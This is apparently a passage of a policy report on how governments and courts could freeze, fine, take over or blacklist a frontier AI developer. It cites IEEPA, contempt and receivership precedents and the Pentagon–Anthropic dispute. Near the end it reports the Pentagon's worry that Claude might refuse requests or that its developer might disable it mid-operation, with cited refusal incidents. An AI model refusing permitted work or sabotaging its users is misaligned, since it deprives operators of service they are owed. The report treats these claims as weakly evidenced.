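A company that loses researchers can outbid its rivals for new ones if it has access to its money. Banks, funds and custodians hold Anthropic's $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments, and regulators oversee all of them.

### How a freeze works

American officials can freeze a company's money in several ways. A prosecutor can ask a judge for a warrant to seize an account, but only for money that probably came from a crime. The Internal Revenue Service can take money from an account without its usual 30 days' notice if it finds that a taxpayer is about to hide assets, but no more than the tax it claims. The broadest power is a blocking order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) that puts the company on the Treasury's sanctions list.

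A blocking order takes effect at once. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds the company's name to its online sanctions list, and large banks act within hours because their software checks customers and payments against that list. The company usually gets no warning, because a warning would give it time to move its money. Each bank has ten business days to report any of the company's assets it holds.

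If a customer pays an invoice, the bank must still accept the payment and put it in an interest-bearing account that nobody can draw on without a licence from OFAC.

The order also forbids Americans to do business with the company. A cloud provider would have to cut off service the same day, even if the company had paid in advance, and the company's American employees would need a licence to keep working. A freeze that covers only the accounts would take much longer to stop the company's work, because suppliers and staff can carry on for as long as they are willing to wait for payment.

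Suppose a frontier developer has a revenue run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $47 billion, a figure reported in 2026. That is about $129 million a day. Suppose also that it spends as much on compute, power and rent as it earns, and that it has 5,300 staff, as Anthropic does, paid an average of $600,000 a year in cash. The table shows when a freeze of its accounts alone would start to hurt the company. The rows overlap because landlords usually pay for power out of the rent.

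| Payment | Assumed size | When missing it causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | $122 million every two weeks | Next payday, though well-paid staff might wait some weeks |
| Cloud, compute and rent | $3.9 billion a month | One to three months, depending on the contract |
| Power for one 1.2 GW site at $50 per megawatt-hour | $43 million a month | Several weeks after an unpaid bill |
| Interest on $36 billion of chip debt at 7% | $210 million a month | About a month after a missed payment, or at once if the loan treats a freeze as a default |

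If this developer had Anthropic's cash, it could replace all its lost sales for 1,022 days, almost three years. It couldn't use that cash once its accounts were frozen, so a freeze is far more dangerous to a rich company than an order to stop selling a model.

To get its money back, the company can ask OFAC for a licence, petition to come off the list, or sue. A licence can cover one payment or permit most business for a time, so officials can keep the company operating on terms they choose. In April 2018 the Treasury sanctioned Rusal, a Russian aluminium producer, because the businessman Oleg Deripaska controlled it. The Treasury repeatedly extended licences that let customers keep dealing with Rusal, and lifted the sanctions in January 2019, after Deripaska gave up control and the company accepted a board with mostly independent directors. An AI company might have to change its ownership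 and board in similar ways.

### What IEEPA requires

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes mainly from abroad, and declare a national emergency. He may then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest". Chief Justice John Roberts described these rules in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court case that ended President Trump's emergency tariffs. The act covers bank transfers only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in them, according to its text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

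A president can easily declare the emergency. Presidents have declared close to 80, most of them using IEEPA, according to a speaker at an event that Brookings summarised. The first, over the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, is still in force. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto. Until 2023 it had never tried to end one that relied on IEEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*.

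The requirement of a foreign interest is harder to meet when the target is American, but frontier developers have many foreign connections. Singapore's state investment fund GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority have invested in Anthropic, and Japan's SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX have invested in OpenAI. Both developers have customers around the world and owe wages to foreign staff. OFAC's rules define an interest very broadly, including indirect interests.

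The company's best argument is that shareholders do not own a company's property. On that view, the government could block GIC's shares and dividends, or a payment from a German customer, but not the rest of Anthropic's bank balance. IEEPA would not apply to a purely American developer with no foreign owners, staff, lenders or customers, but no such frontier developer exists.

Courts have allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of American organisations. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to unfreeze those of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that the government suspected of funding terrorism. The court considered who might control and benefit from the money rather than who legally owned it. That reasoning fits a charity that sends money abroad much better than a company that spends most of its money in the United States. Judges have also deferred less to agencies'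 readings of statutes since 2024, so the Treasury might lose if such a company challenged a freeze in court.

Winning a court challenge could take years, however. The Treasury froze the assets of Al Haramain, an Oregon charity, in February 2004. An appeals court held in 2011 that the Treasury had generally needed a warrant to do so.

IEEPA has other limits. The president can block property but can't take ownership of it unless the United States is in armed conflict or under attack. He also can't use the act to restrict informational materials, which is one reason federal judges stopped his attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in 2020. The threat also has to be foreign. A dispute over a Pentagon contract's terms would not qualify, so officials would have to point to something like Chinese theft of model weights. Judges seldom question a president's finding that such a threat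 exists.

### What the tariff ruling changed

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports. The majority said that the power to regulate does not normally include the power to tax, and that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs before.

The ruling did not limit the government's power to freeze assets. It listed prohibiting transactions as an example of what the act allows, and described the act's powers as covering "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce" as well as foreigners. That phrase would help a government that wanted to freeze the assets of an American developer with foreign customers.

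One part of the opinion might help a developer, where Roberts wrote that a president needs clear authority from Congress to use a power of great economic importance, even in an emergency. But only two other justices joined that part, and IEEPA explicitly mentions blocking. A developer would probably do better to argue that foreigners hold no interest in most of its money.

The tariff case also shows how slowly courts can act. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in May 2025 but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled almost nine months later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Most importers could pay tariffs for that long, but a company that couldn't use its bank accounts would need a judge's help within days.

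### Canada, 2022

On 14 February 2022 Canada's government invoked the Emergencies Act against protesters who had blocked streets in Ottawa and several border crossings over Covid restrictions. The Logic (2022) reported that the finance industry was still waiting the next day to hear what the new rules were. The government then ordered banks, insurers and payment firms to stop serving anyone involved in the blockades and to report that person's property to the police or the intelligence service. The order also protected the firms from lawsuits if they complied in good faith, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Invocation of the Emergencies Act and Related Measures* (2022).

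No judge approved the freezes. The police sent names, and the banks decided which accounts to freeze, according to *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022) by the RCMP, Canada's national police force. The RCMP counted at least 257 frozen accounts. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a finance ministry official put the total at about 280 accounts, cards and credit lines holding roughly C$8 million. Banks began lifting the freezes on 21 February, the government revoked the order on 23 February, and every account was open again a day later.

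The protesters won in court long afterwards, when a Federal Court judge ruled on 23 January 2024 that the government had exceeded its powers, according to Western Standard's *Supreme Court to hear Carney government's Emergencies Act appeal*. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed in *2026 FCA 6* (2026), and found that making banks hand over customers' information without a warrant breached the right against unreasonable searches. According to Mondaq, the court considered that the order had in effect made the banks agents of the police. The Supreme Court of Canada has agreed to hear the government's appeal, as Bronskill (2026) reported in *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies*.

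The Canadian government froze the accounts of people who had little money, for nine days at most. It had to pass on their names one by one, which was slow and caused mistakes. A single large company would be easier to find, and one letter to each of its banks would be enough to freeze its accounts.

### Brazil, 2024

In late August 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's bank accounts to secure payment of fines against the social network X, Congresso em Foco reported. X had refused to remove certain users. Moraes treated the two companies as one group because Elon Musk controlled both, and another justice left the freeze in place. Starlink objected that it had not been able to defend itself, according to Correio Braziliense (2024).

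The freeze also covered property, vehicles, boats and aircraft, and Moraes told the central bank to stop Starlink from sending money abroad or receiving it from there. Within days, Starlink dropped its refusal to block X (Carvalho, 2024, *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil*). The telecoms regulator could also have taken away Starlink's licence, so the freeze may not have been decisive.

On 11 September Moraes ordered the banks to transfer R$18.35 million (about $3.3 million) to the treasury. Citibank and Itaú had done so by the next day, and he then unblocked the accounts, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). About R$11 million came from Starlink and R$7.3 million from X, according to Correio Braziliense. The court had collected the fines without X's cooperation, but X stayed blocked across the country. In early October X paid another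 R$28.6 million in fines into the wrong government account, and Moraes would not lift the block until the money reached the right one, according to JURIST's *Brazil supreme court rules fine must reach correct account to lift X* (2024).

American courts are much more reluctant to make one company pay another's debts just because the two share an owner. If they did, pressure on Anthropic could extend to its investors, and pressure on xAI could extend to SpaceX's rocket business.

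### The judges of the International Criminal Court

By December 2025 the United States had sanctioned 11 officials of the International Criminal Court, which is based in The Hague. In February President Trump declared an emergency under IEEPA over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Treasury added four judges on 5 June, two more judges and two deputy prosecutors on 20 August, and another two judges in December. An American who knowingly helps any of them risks a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

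Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, said that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed his accounts. A hotel booking he made in France through the American website Expedia was cancelled within hours. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards because the main card networks are American. Some European banks also refused to serve the judges. No European law required this, but the banks evidently feared losing access to dollars.

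The judges are foreigners, so the government had no difficulty showing a foreign interest. It could use the same power more easily on a foreign founder or research director than on an American executive. The sanctions affected the judges' daily lives but did not stop them from working. A researcher with a mortgage and children at school might change jobs to avoid similar sanctions.

### Pressure without an order

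Banks sometimes drop a customer because officials disapprove of it. In December 2010, the month Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Bank of America stopped handling payments to it. WikiLeaks said this cost it 95% of its revenue. A month later the Treasury said it did not have the evidence to put WikiLeaks on the sanctions list, so the companies had cut off payments that the government could not lawfully have ordered them to stop.

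Bank supervisors are well placed to pressure banks privately. They regularly inspect large banks and can make supervision expensive, and the law generally forbids a bank to reveal what they said. In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, wrote to about two dozen banks asking them to pause or limit their cryptocurrency business. The letters became public only after the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase sued for them. An AI developer that lost its bank through such pressure could rely on the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling against official coercion of private firms, but would have trouble getting the evidence.

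Trump signed an order in August 2025 against banks closing accounts for political reasons, and regulators stopped marking banks down for having customers who might harm the banks' reputation. A later administration could reverse these policies, and the current one could ignore them in a particular case.

Informal pressure on banks is weaker than a formal freeze, because the company keeps its money. A bank that closes an account normally gives some weeks' notice and returns the balance. Many banks would want a customer with over $100 billion, and the pressure would fail if just one large bank accepted the company.

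### Could a company do without banks?

Cryptocurrency would work better for wages than for compute. If the developer in the example had bought $1 billion of Bitcoin before the freeze, it could pay its staff for about 16 weeks but cover its other bills for only about eight days. Bitcoin has no issuer that could disable it, and Newton Crypto, a Canadian trading platform, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance that it could not freeze money in customers' private wallets. But staff would need a platform or a bank to turn their coins into dollars, and the police gave such platforms 170 Bitcoin addresses to block. Stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a dollar each, are easier to spend but easier to freeze, because the issuer can disable them. An American law passed in 2025 requires issuers to have this ability by January 2027.

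Cash held abroad would last longer if a foreign bank were willing to release it. A tenth of Anthropic's money would cover the example developer's $129 million of daily costs for about 100 days. But most international dollar payments pass through banks in New York, and a foreign bank that helps a sanctioned customer risks its own American business. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion for moving money on behalf of sanctioned clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A freeze limited to domestic accounts would not expose foreign banks to this risk, so the company might get its money within days. An American judge could still order the company's executives to return the money to the United States.

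A developer could also let some suppliers use its models instead of paying them money. Amazon and Google, which resell Claude, could keep Anthropic's share of that revenue instead of billing Anthropic for compute. This might cover a large part of the company's costs for months without any money passing through its accounts. Under a blocking order, OFAC's rules prohibit the arrangement, because the share that Amazon owes Anthropic would be frozen property. Staff would still need wages in money, and a chip manufacturer in Taiwan would probably want cash.

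Otherwise the company would have to rely on credit. Suppliers that let the example developer's bills go unpaid for 90 days would in effect lend it $11.6 billion. Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic, might rather extend it credit than see it fail, unless a blocking order made the loan a crime.

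## Courts: injunctions, contempt and receivership

A government can freeze a company's accounts in an afternoon and leave a judge to decide later whether that was lawful. Going to court first is slower, but it can give a judge more power over the company than most officials have. An ordinary lawsuit can lead to escalating fines, jail for executives and, as a last resort, a court-appointed receiver running the company. Governments, rivals, shareholders and customers can all bring such suits.

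### From complaint to receiver

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The table shows the usual sequence in American federal courts when a company resists an injunction.

| Step | What the court must find | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Facts that, if true, would support a plausible claim | The company normally has 21 days to respond |
| Temporary restraining order | Immediate harm that money could not repair | Hours or days; the order lasts up to 14 days, and a judge can extend it |
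| Preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial | The plaintiff will probably win and would otherwise suffer such harm, and the order is fair and in the public interest | Weeks to months |
| Contempt | Clear and convincing evidence that the company disobeyed a clear order | Days to months after the breach |
| Daily fines | The company can still end them by obeying | From the date the judge sets |
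| Detention of officers | The officer could obey and refuses | Can begin at the hearing |
| Monitor, who watches the company and reports to the judge | Good reason to doubt that the company will obey unwatched | Some weeks to choose the person |
| Receiver, who takes control of the company | Fraud, insolvency, waste of assets or repeated disobedience, and no milder remedy likely to work | Same day in urgent fraud cases, otherwise months or years |

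A judge can appoint a receiver without waiting for a company to disobey an injunction. In February 2009 a federal judge in Texas put the financier Allen Stanford's companies under a receiver as soon as the Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of fraud. If a frontier AI developer sold shares to the public, the SEC could bring a case over false statements in its prospectus, though a disputed sentence about risk would make a far weaker case than Stanford's fake investment returns.

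A federal injunction against a company also binds its officers, employees and lawyers, and anyone else who knows about the order and actively helps the company break it. If a judge ordered a developer to stop training a model, a cloud host that knew this and kept the training run going would risk contempt too.

### Orders against AI companies so far

Private suits against AI companies have mostly stayed in their early stages, but even then a judge can change how a company works. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, because it might contain evidence of copying. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. It now had to keep those of most users, though not Enterprise customers, for more than four months, although no court had found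 that it had done anything wrong. Judge Wang later made OpenAI hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

A temporary order can also take a researcher off a project. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had left to join OpenAI, accusing him of stealing trade secrets. Within days Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI, but Lin dismissed that case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal anything, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

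Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders "stole a charity" by moving to a structure with a for-profit arm. He wanted the court to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, undo the restructuring, and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied him a preliminary injunction, and OpenAI finished restructuring that October, while the case was awaiting trial.

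On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge agreed. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal, and an antitrust claim was still unresolved, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).

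The trial made public hundreds of pages of emails, messages and meeting notes, including Brockman's personal diaries, so a competitor that sues can learn a lot even if it loses. California's attorney general, who supervises charities, got more from OpenAI without a trial. After months of negotiation, the company agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of the for-profit business.

A developer might fear an order to destroy a model more than any of these measures. A 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Those models were far smaller than a frontier developer's.

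### A fine that doubles every day

A company that refuses to obey a court order commits contempt. Civil contempt is meant to make the company comply, while criminal contempt punishes it for disobeying. Civil contempt can move quickly, as it did against Twitter, now called X, after prosecutors obtained a search warrant on 17 January 2023 for data from Donald Trump's account. A separate order barred Twitter from disclosing the warrant for 180 days. Twitter missed the 27 January deadline and said it would hand over nothing until the court had ruled on the secrecy order.

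Judge Florence Pan (2023), in *In re Sealed Case*, set out the three steps that civil contempt requires. A court issues an order. If the company disobeys, the court finds it in contempt and threatens a specific penalty unless it complies. If it still doesn't comply, the court collects the penalty. In that case, prosecutors asked on 2 February for a contempt hearing against Twitter, and the district court held one on 7 February. The district judge asked Twitter's lawyer whether the company could produce everything by 5 pm that day, and she said she believed it could. The court accepted the prosecutors' proposal of $50,000 for the first day, doubling every day after that, and noted that Twitter had sold for over $40 billion.

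The total after *n* days is

$50,000 × (2^*n* − 1).

| Days of disobedience | Fine for that day | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| 10 | $25.6 million | $51.2 million |
| 20 | $26.2 billion | $52.4 billion |
| 31 | $53.7 trillion | $107 trillion |

Twitter finished handing over the data 51 hours late. Because the fine doubled each midnight, the court counted the delay as three days and charged Twitter $350,000. Twitter later pointed out that the fine would have exceeded the world's annual economic output after about a month, as the table shows. The appeals court upheld the fine, partly because Twitter had never objected to the formula, but Judge Pan warned that a doubling fine with no upper limit "generally would be improper".

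A frontier developer should therefore expect a cap, and its size matters a great deal. Pan cited several earlier fines of $50,000 a day against large institutions, including banks worth billions. At that rate, Anthropic's $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments would last about 7,200 years. If the fine doubled daily without a cap, the money would run out on the 22nd day. A judge might instead let the fine double until day 12 and then hold it at $102.4 million a day, somewhat less than a day's sales for the developer with $47 billion of yearly revenue. Anthropic's reserves would then last about three and a half years.

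A company that expected a decisive lead within months might consider that a reasonable price. The judge could raise the cap, but would have to show that the fine was still meant to coerce. In *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court threw out $52 million of fines on a miners' union because they punished past breaches of a complicated injunction, and the union should have had a jury trial. A daily fine for failing to do one definite thing is much less likely to be thrown out, since the company can stop it at any time by complying. An order to hand over the weights is therefore easier to enforce with fines than an order about how the company may train its models.

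Twitter's constitutional objection to the secrecy order did not delay enforcement of the warrant either. The court considered the objection weeks later. A company that thinks an order is unlawful has to obey it during an appeal unless a judge suspends it.

### Jail and monitors

When fines fail, a judge can jail people who are able to obey but refuse. They go free as soon as they comply, so no jury is necessary and the detention has no fixed length. H. Beatty Chadwick, a Pennsylvania lawyer, spent 14 years in jail for not handing over about $2.5 million in a divorce case. He insisted that he no longer had the money. A judge released him in 2009 after concluding that more time in jail would not make him comply. An executive could escape detention by showing that he cannot comply, but if that is because a colleague refuses to approve a transfer of model weights, for example, the judge could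 jail the colleague.

Companies rarely refuse a court order outright and are more likely to obey it in a way that defeats its purpose. In September 2021 Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who later heard Musk's case, ordered Apple to let app developers point customers to other ways of paying. Apple eventually did so but charged a commission of up to 27% on those payments. In April 2025 she found that Apple had wilfully broken the order, and it changed its rules within days. Appeals account for part of the three and a half years between the order and that change.

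The order to Apple concerned a public app store, where anyone could see what Apple had done. A judge who ordered an AI developer to stop a training run would have to rely on what the company reported, or on a monitor with engineers who understood its logs, because outsiders can't see what the developer's chips are computing. Apple had a monitor from 2013 to 2015 in a separate case, after a judge found that it had conspired to raise e-book prices. Apple fought him over access and his fees, and he could report problems to the judge but couldn't give Apple's managers instructions.

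### Selling a healthy company: TransPerfect

A court can also take decisions away from a company's owners even when the company is profitable and has broken no order. The translation company TransPerfect had more than 3,500 full-time staff. Its founders, Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, were its two chief executives and only directors. Elting held half the shares, and Shawe and his mother held the other half. The founders blocked each other's decisions on pay, leases and acquisitions, and staff were leaving.

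In May 2014 Elting asked Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, to appoint a custodian to sell the company. Delaware law lets a shareholder ask for a custodian when the shareholders are too divided to elect directors, or when a divided board threatens the business with irreparable injury. Justice Collins Seitz explained in *Shawe v. Elting* (2017) that a solvent company gets a custodian and an insolvent one a receiver. A custodian has a receiver's powers but must keep the business going unless the court orders otherwise.

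The judge, Andre Bouchard, first had the custodian mediate. He considered making him a permanent third director, but that could have involved the court in the company's affairs for decades. In August 2015 he ordered a sale. The custodian could sign the contract on behalf of shareholders who objected to it (Bouchard, 2018, *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc*). The custodian could also seek sanctions against any employee who failed to cooperate. He or his advisers approached about 97 possible buyers, and the winner was Shawe, who had fought the sale throughout. Elting received about $287 million after tax for her half. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result on 3 May 2018 (Fox Rothschild, 2018, *Chancery approves sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc*), almost four years after Elting first asked for a sale.

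Bouchard called a forced sale a last resort, and Justice Karen Valihura, dissenting in *Shawe v. Elting*, described it as "one of the most extreme remedies possible". It would also be hard to use against Anthropic, another Delaware corporation. Only a shareholder can apply. The American government could become one, as it did when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but it would still need a deadlock. The seven founders who control most of Anthropic's shareholder votes cannot tie unless one of them abstains or leaves.

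Delaware's attorney general can also ask the state's Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a company that has abused its corporate powers, and the court can then appoint a receiver to wind the company up. Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there, so it has a strong reason not to do this to a famous company.

### Taking over in a weekend: Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

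The American government took control of two much larger companies far faster and without a lawsuit. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them for investors, and they now back roughly 70% of American mortgages. On Saturday 6 September 2008 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put both into conservatorship, meaning it ran them itself. Both boards agreed, according to FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships*.

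The governing law, the U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, gives the agency 12 grounds for taking control, including unsafe business practices, hiding records from inspectors and the board's consent. Directors who consent in good faith are not liable to shareholders, which removes one of their main reasons to resist. The agency immediately takes over the powers of the company, its shareholders, its officers and its directors. The company has 30 days to ask a judge to remove the agency. After that, the law, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) quoted it to the Supreme Court, bars courts from any action that would "restrain or affect" the agency's work as conservator. The D.C. Circuit (2017) rejected most of the shareholders' claims on that basis.

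Both companies opened as usual on the Monday. FHFA, their regulator, announced that it had chosen new chief executives and asked the old ones to stay and help with the handover. It needed very few people to cooperate, because the staff kept their jobs and the Treasury promised to keep the companies solvent.

No such law exists for AI companies. The FHFA's powers cover only the housing finance companies it regulates, and the U.S. Code's *Powers and duties of the Corporation* gives similar powers only over failing financial firms. But the president signed the 2008 law on 30 July, less than six weeks before the takeover. In a crisis that frightened both parties, Congress might pass a comparable law for frontier developers as quickly.

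Returning the companies to private owners has been much harder. The conservatorships were meant to be temporary but have lasted 18 years (Delouya, 2026, *Trump administration’s plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie*). The latest attempt to end them collapsed in 2026 (Pascus, 2026, *How the push to privatization fell apart*). Control has also passed to people no one had in mind in 2008. In 2025 a new director, Bill Pulte, dismissed many of the companies' board members and made himself chairman of both. Federal law bars the director from holding a post at either company (KIOS, 2026, *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky*), though the agency maintains that he had the authority. An AI company under a conservator would likewise answer to whoever won the next presidential election.

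### What a receiver would need at a frontier developer

A court order appointing a receiver typically gives him formal control, from the first day, of the company's bank accounts, buildings, records and passwords, along with the board's powers and the right to hire and dismiss staff. Banks will usually accept his signature once they see a certified copy of the order. If the company has property in several federal districts, he must also file the order in each of them within ten days. For Anthropic, that would mean every district where it leases a data center.

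A receiver with legal authority over a company's computer systems can do little with them without the passwords. In July 2008 Terry Childs, an engineer who ran San Francisco's main computer network, refused to give its passwords to his managers. Police arrested him, and he gave the passwords to the mayor from jail more than a week later. Until then the network kept running, but nobody else could change its settings. An AI developer's cloud hosts could help a receiver avoid this problem by transferring the administrator accounts to him, as they do for companies that have lost access. He would then control the rented machines within hours or days.

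The weights are harder for a receiver to obtain. He could put his own people in charge of Anthropic's two-person approvals only if someone who understood the system changed it for him. He might get around the approvals, because a model's weights normally sit unencrypted in the chips' memory while it answers questions, and a skilled engineer who controlled those machines could probably copy the weights.

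A receiver would also have to stop anyone else from copying the model in the first hours, while old staff still had access and new staff did not know what to watch for. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and John Ray replaced Sam Bankman-Fried as its chief executive, thieves took more than $400 million from its digital wallets that night. Employees moved what they could to safer storage during the theft. Unlike stolen money, which creditors can sometimes recover, a copied model cannot be recovered.

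AI engineers are scarce, and a court won't force them to do their jobs, though it can jail one for withholding a company password. California doesn't enforce most agreements not to join a competitor, so a developer's staff could resign, as most of OpenAI's threatened to do in 2023, and start work for a rival the next day. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple challenged the order, and some of its engineers reportedly said they would resign rather than write it. The FBI found another way to unlock the phone and dropped the case six weeks after the order.

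How much of this matters depends on the receiver's task. To shut the company down, the receiver would need its hosts and landlords, and perhaps none of its researchers. To keep selling the existing models, the receiver would need the engineers who run them, and they might well stay, as Fannie Mae's staff did. To continue the research, the receiver would need people who believed in the new management, and a lawyer picked by a judge would have trouble persuading them.

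### When the company ignores the judge

Federal judges have no police of their own and rely on the US Marshals Service, which carries out their orders, arrests people for contempt and can force its way into a building. The service belongs to the Justice Department, so when the department sues an AI company, it would usually also control the officers who enforce the result. This arrangement can make enforcement harder for other plaintiffs. In the case over xAI's gas turbines, the Justice Department took the company's side against a private plaintiff. If the judge eventually ordered the turbines off and xAI refused, she would have to rely on marshals whose superiors had supported the company in court.

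A judge in that position can appoint someone else to deliver an order or prosecute a contempt, but a private lawyer cannot force entry to a guarded data center. The president can also pardon a criminal contempt, as Trump did for the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017, though most lawyers think he cannot cancel a civil contempt fine that the company could end by obeying. State courts use sheriffs and state police, who answer to neither the president nor the Justice Department.

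A court can avoid much of this by giving orders to other companies. A judge can order a bank to pay a fine from the company's account, as a Brazilian judge did with X and Starlink, or order a host to stop running a model. Banks and hosts have little to gain from being held in contempt for another company's sake. If a developer owned its data center, generated its own power and kept its money out of banks' reach, the judge would have only its staff to give orders to, and marshals would have to enter the building by force.

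## What holds a government back from using these powers

The US government has used few of these powers against a frontier developer, and it withdrew the strongest, the June export order, after 18 days. The law limits what officials may do, coercion can hurt the government as much as the company, and officials often have other reasons not to act. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best test of these restraints so far, because two courts examined the government's reasons for punishing a frontier developer.

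### How a contract dispute became a blacklisting

The Department of War gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The terms for using Claude always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude, or alter or shut down a model the department has installed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

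In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data. In January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, which left his negotiators little room to compromise.

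On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Froman pointed out in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that the government had never applied the label to an American company. The two threats also contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

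Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the military, to stop renting computers to Anthropic.

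Several agencies cut off Claude that day, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. But on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Pentagon negotiator Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth based the designation on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate what the government buys. On 9 March Anthropic challenged his use of the first law in a federal court in San Francisco and his use of the second in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

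In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's announcement, and on 27 August she ruled them unlawful. The department's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a backdoor, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining justification was distrust of Anthropic, which Michael had blamed largely on the company's statements to the press. Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a fair hearing. She also found that section 3252 did not allow a ban on contractors' private business with Anthropic,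 though the department could still buy its AI from someone else.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not need to find a backdoor, because Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests and could train them to refuse more.

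The evidence for this fear was weak. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on a dispute over whether the contract allowed a military operation. Lin's ruling describes what appear to be the same two incidents. In the first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the second, Amodei had told the department he did not object to the operation.

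The two courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the department acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, and that the department's failure to follow the required procedure first made no difference. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as requiring malicious intent, as section 3252 does.

In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried makes the best case for the Pentagon. A supplier that might withdraw in a crisis is a military weakness even if its reasons are good, and an operation that used several companies' models might satisfy one company's rules and break another's. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason for a label that also stops contractors using Claude in their work for the department. Every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading would let the department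 apply the label to almost any of them.

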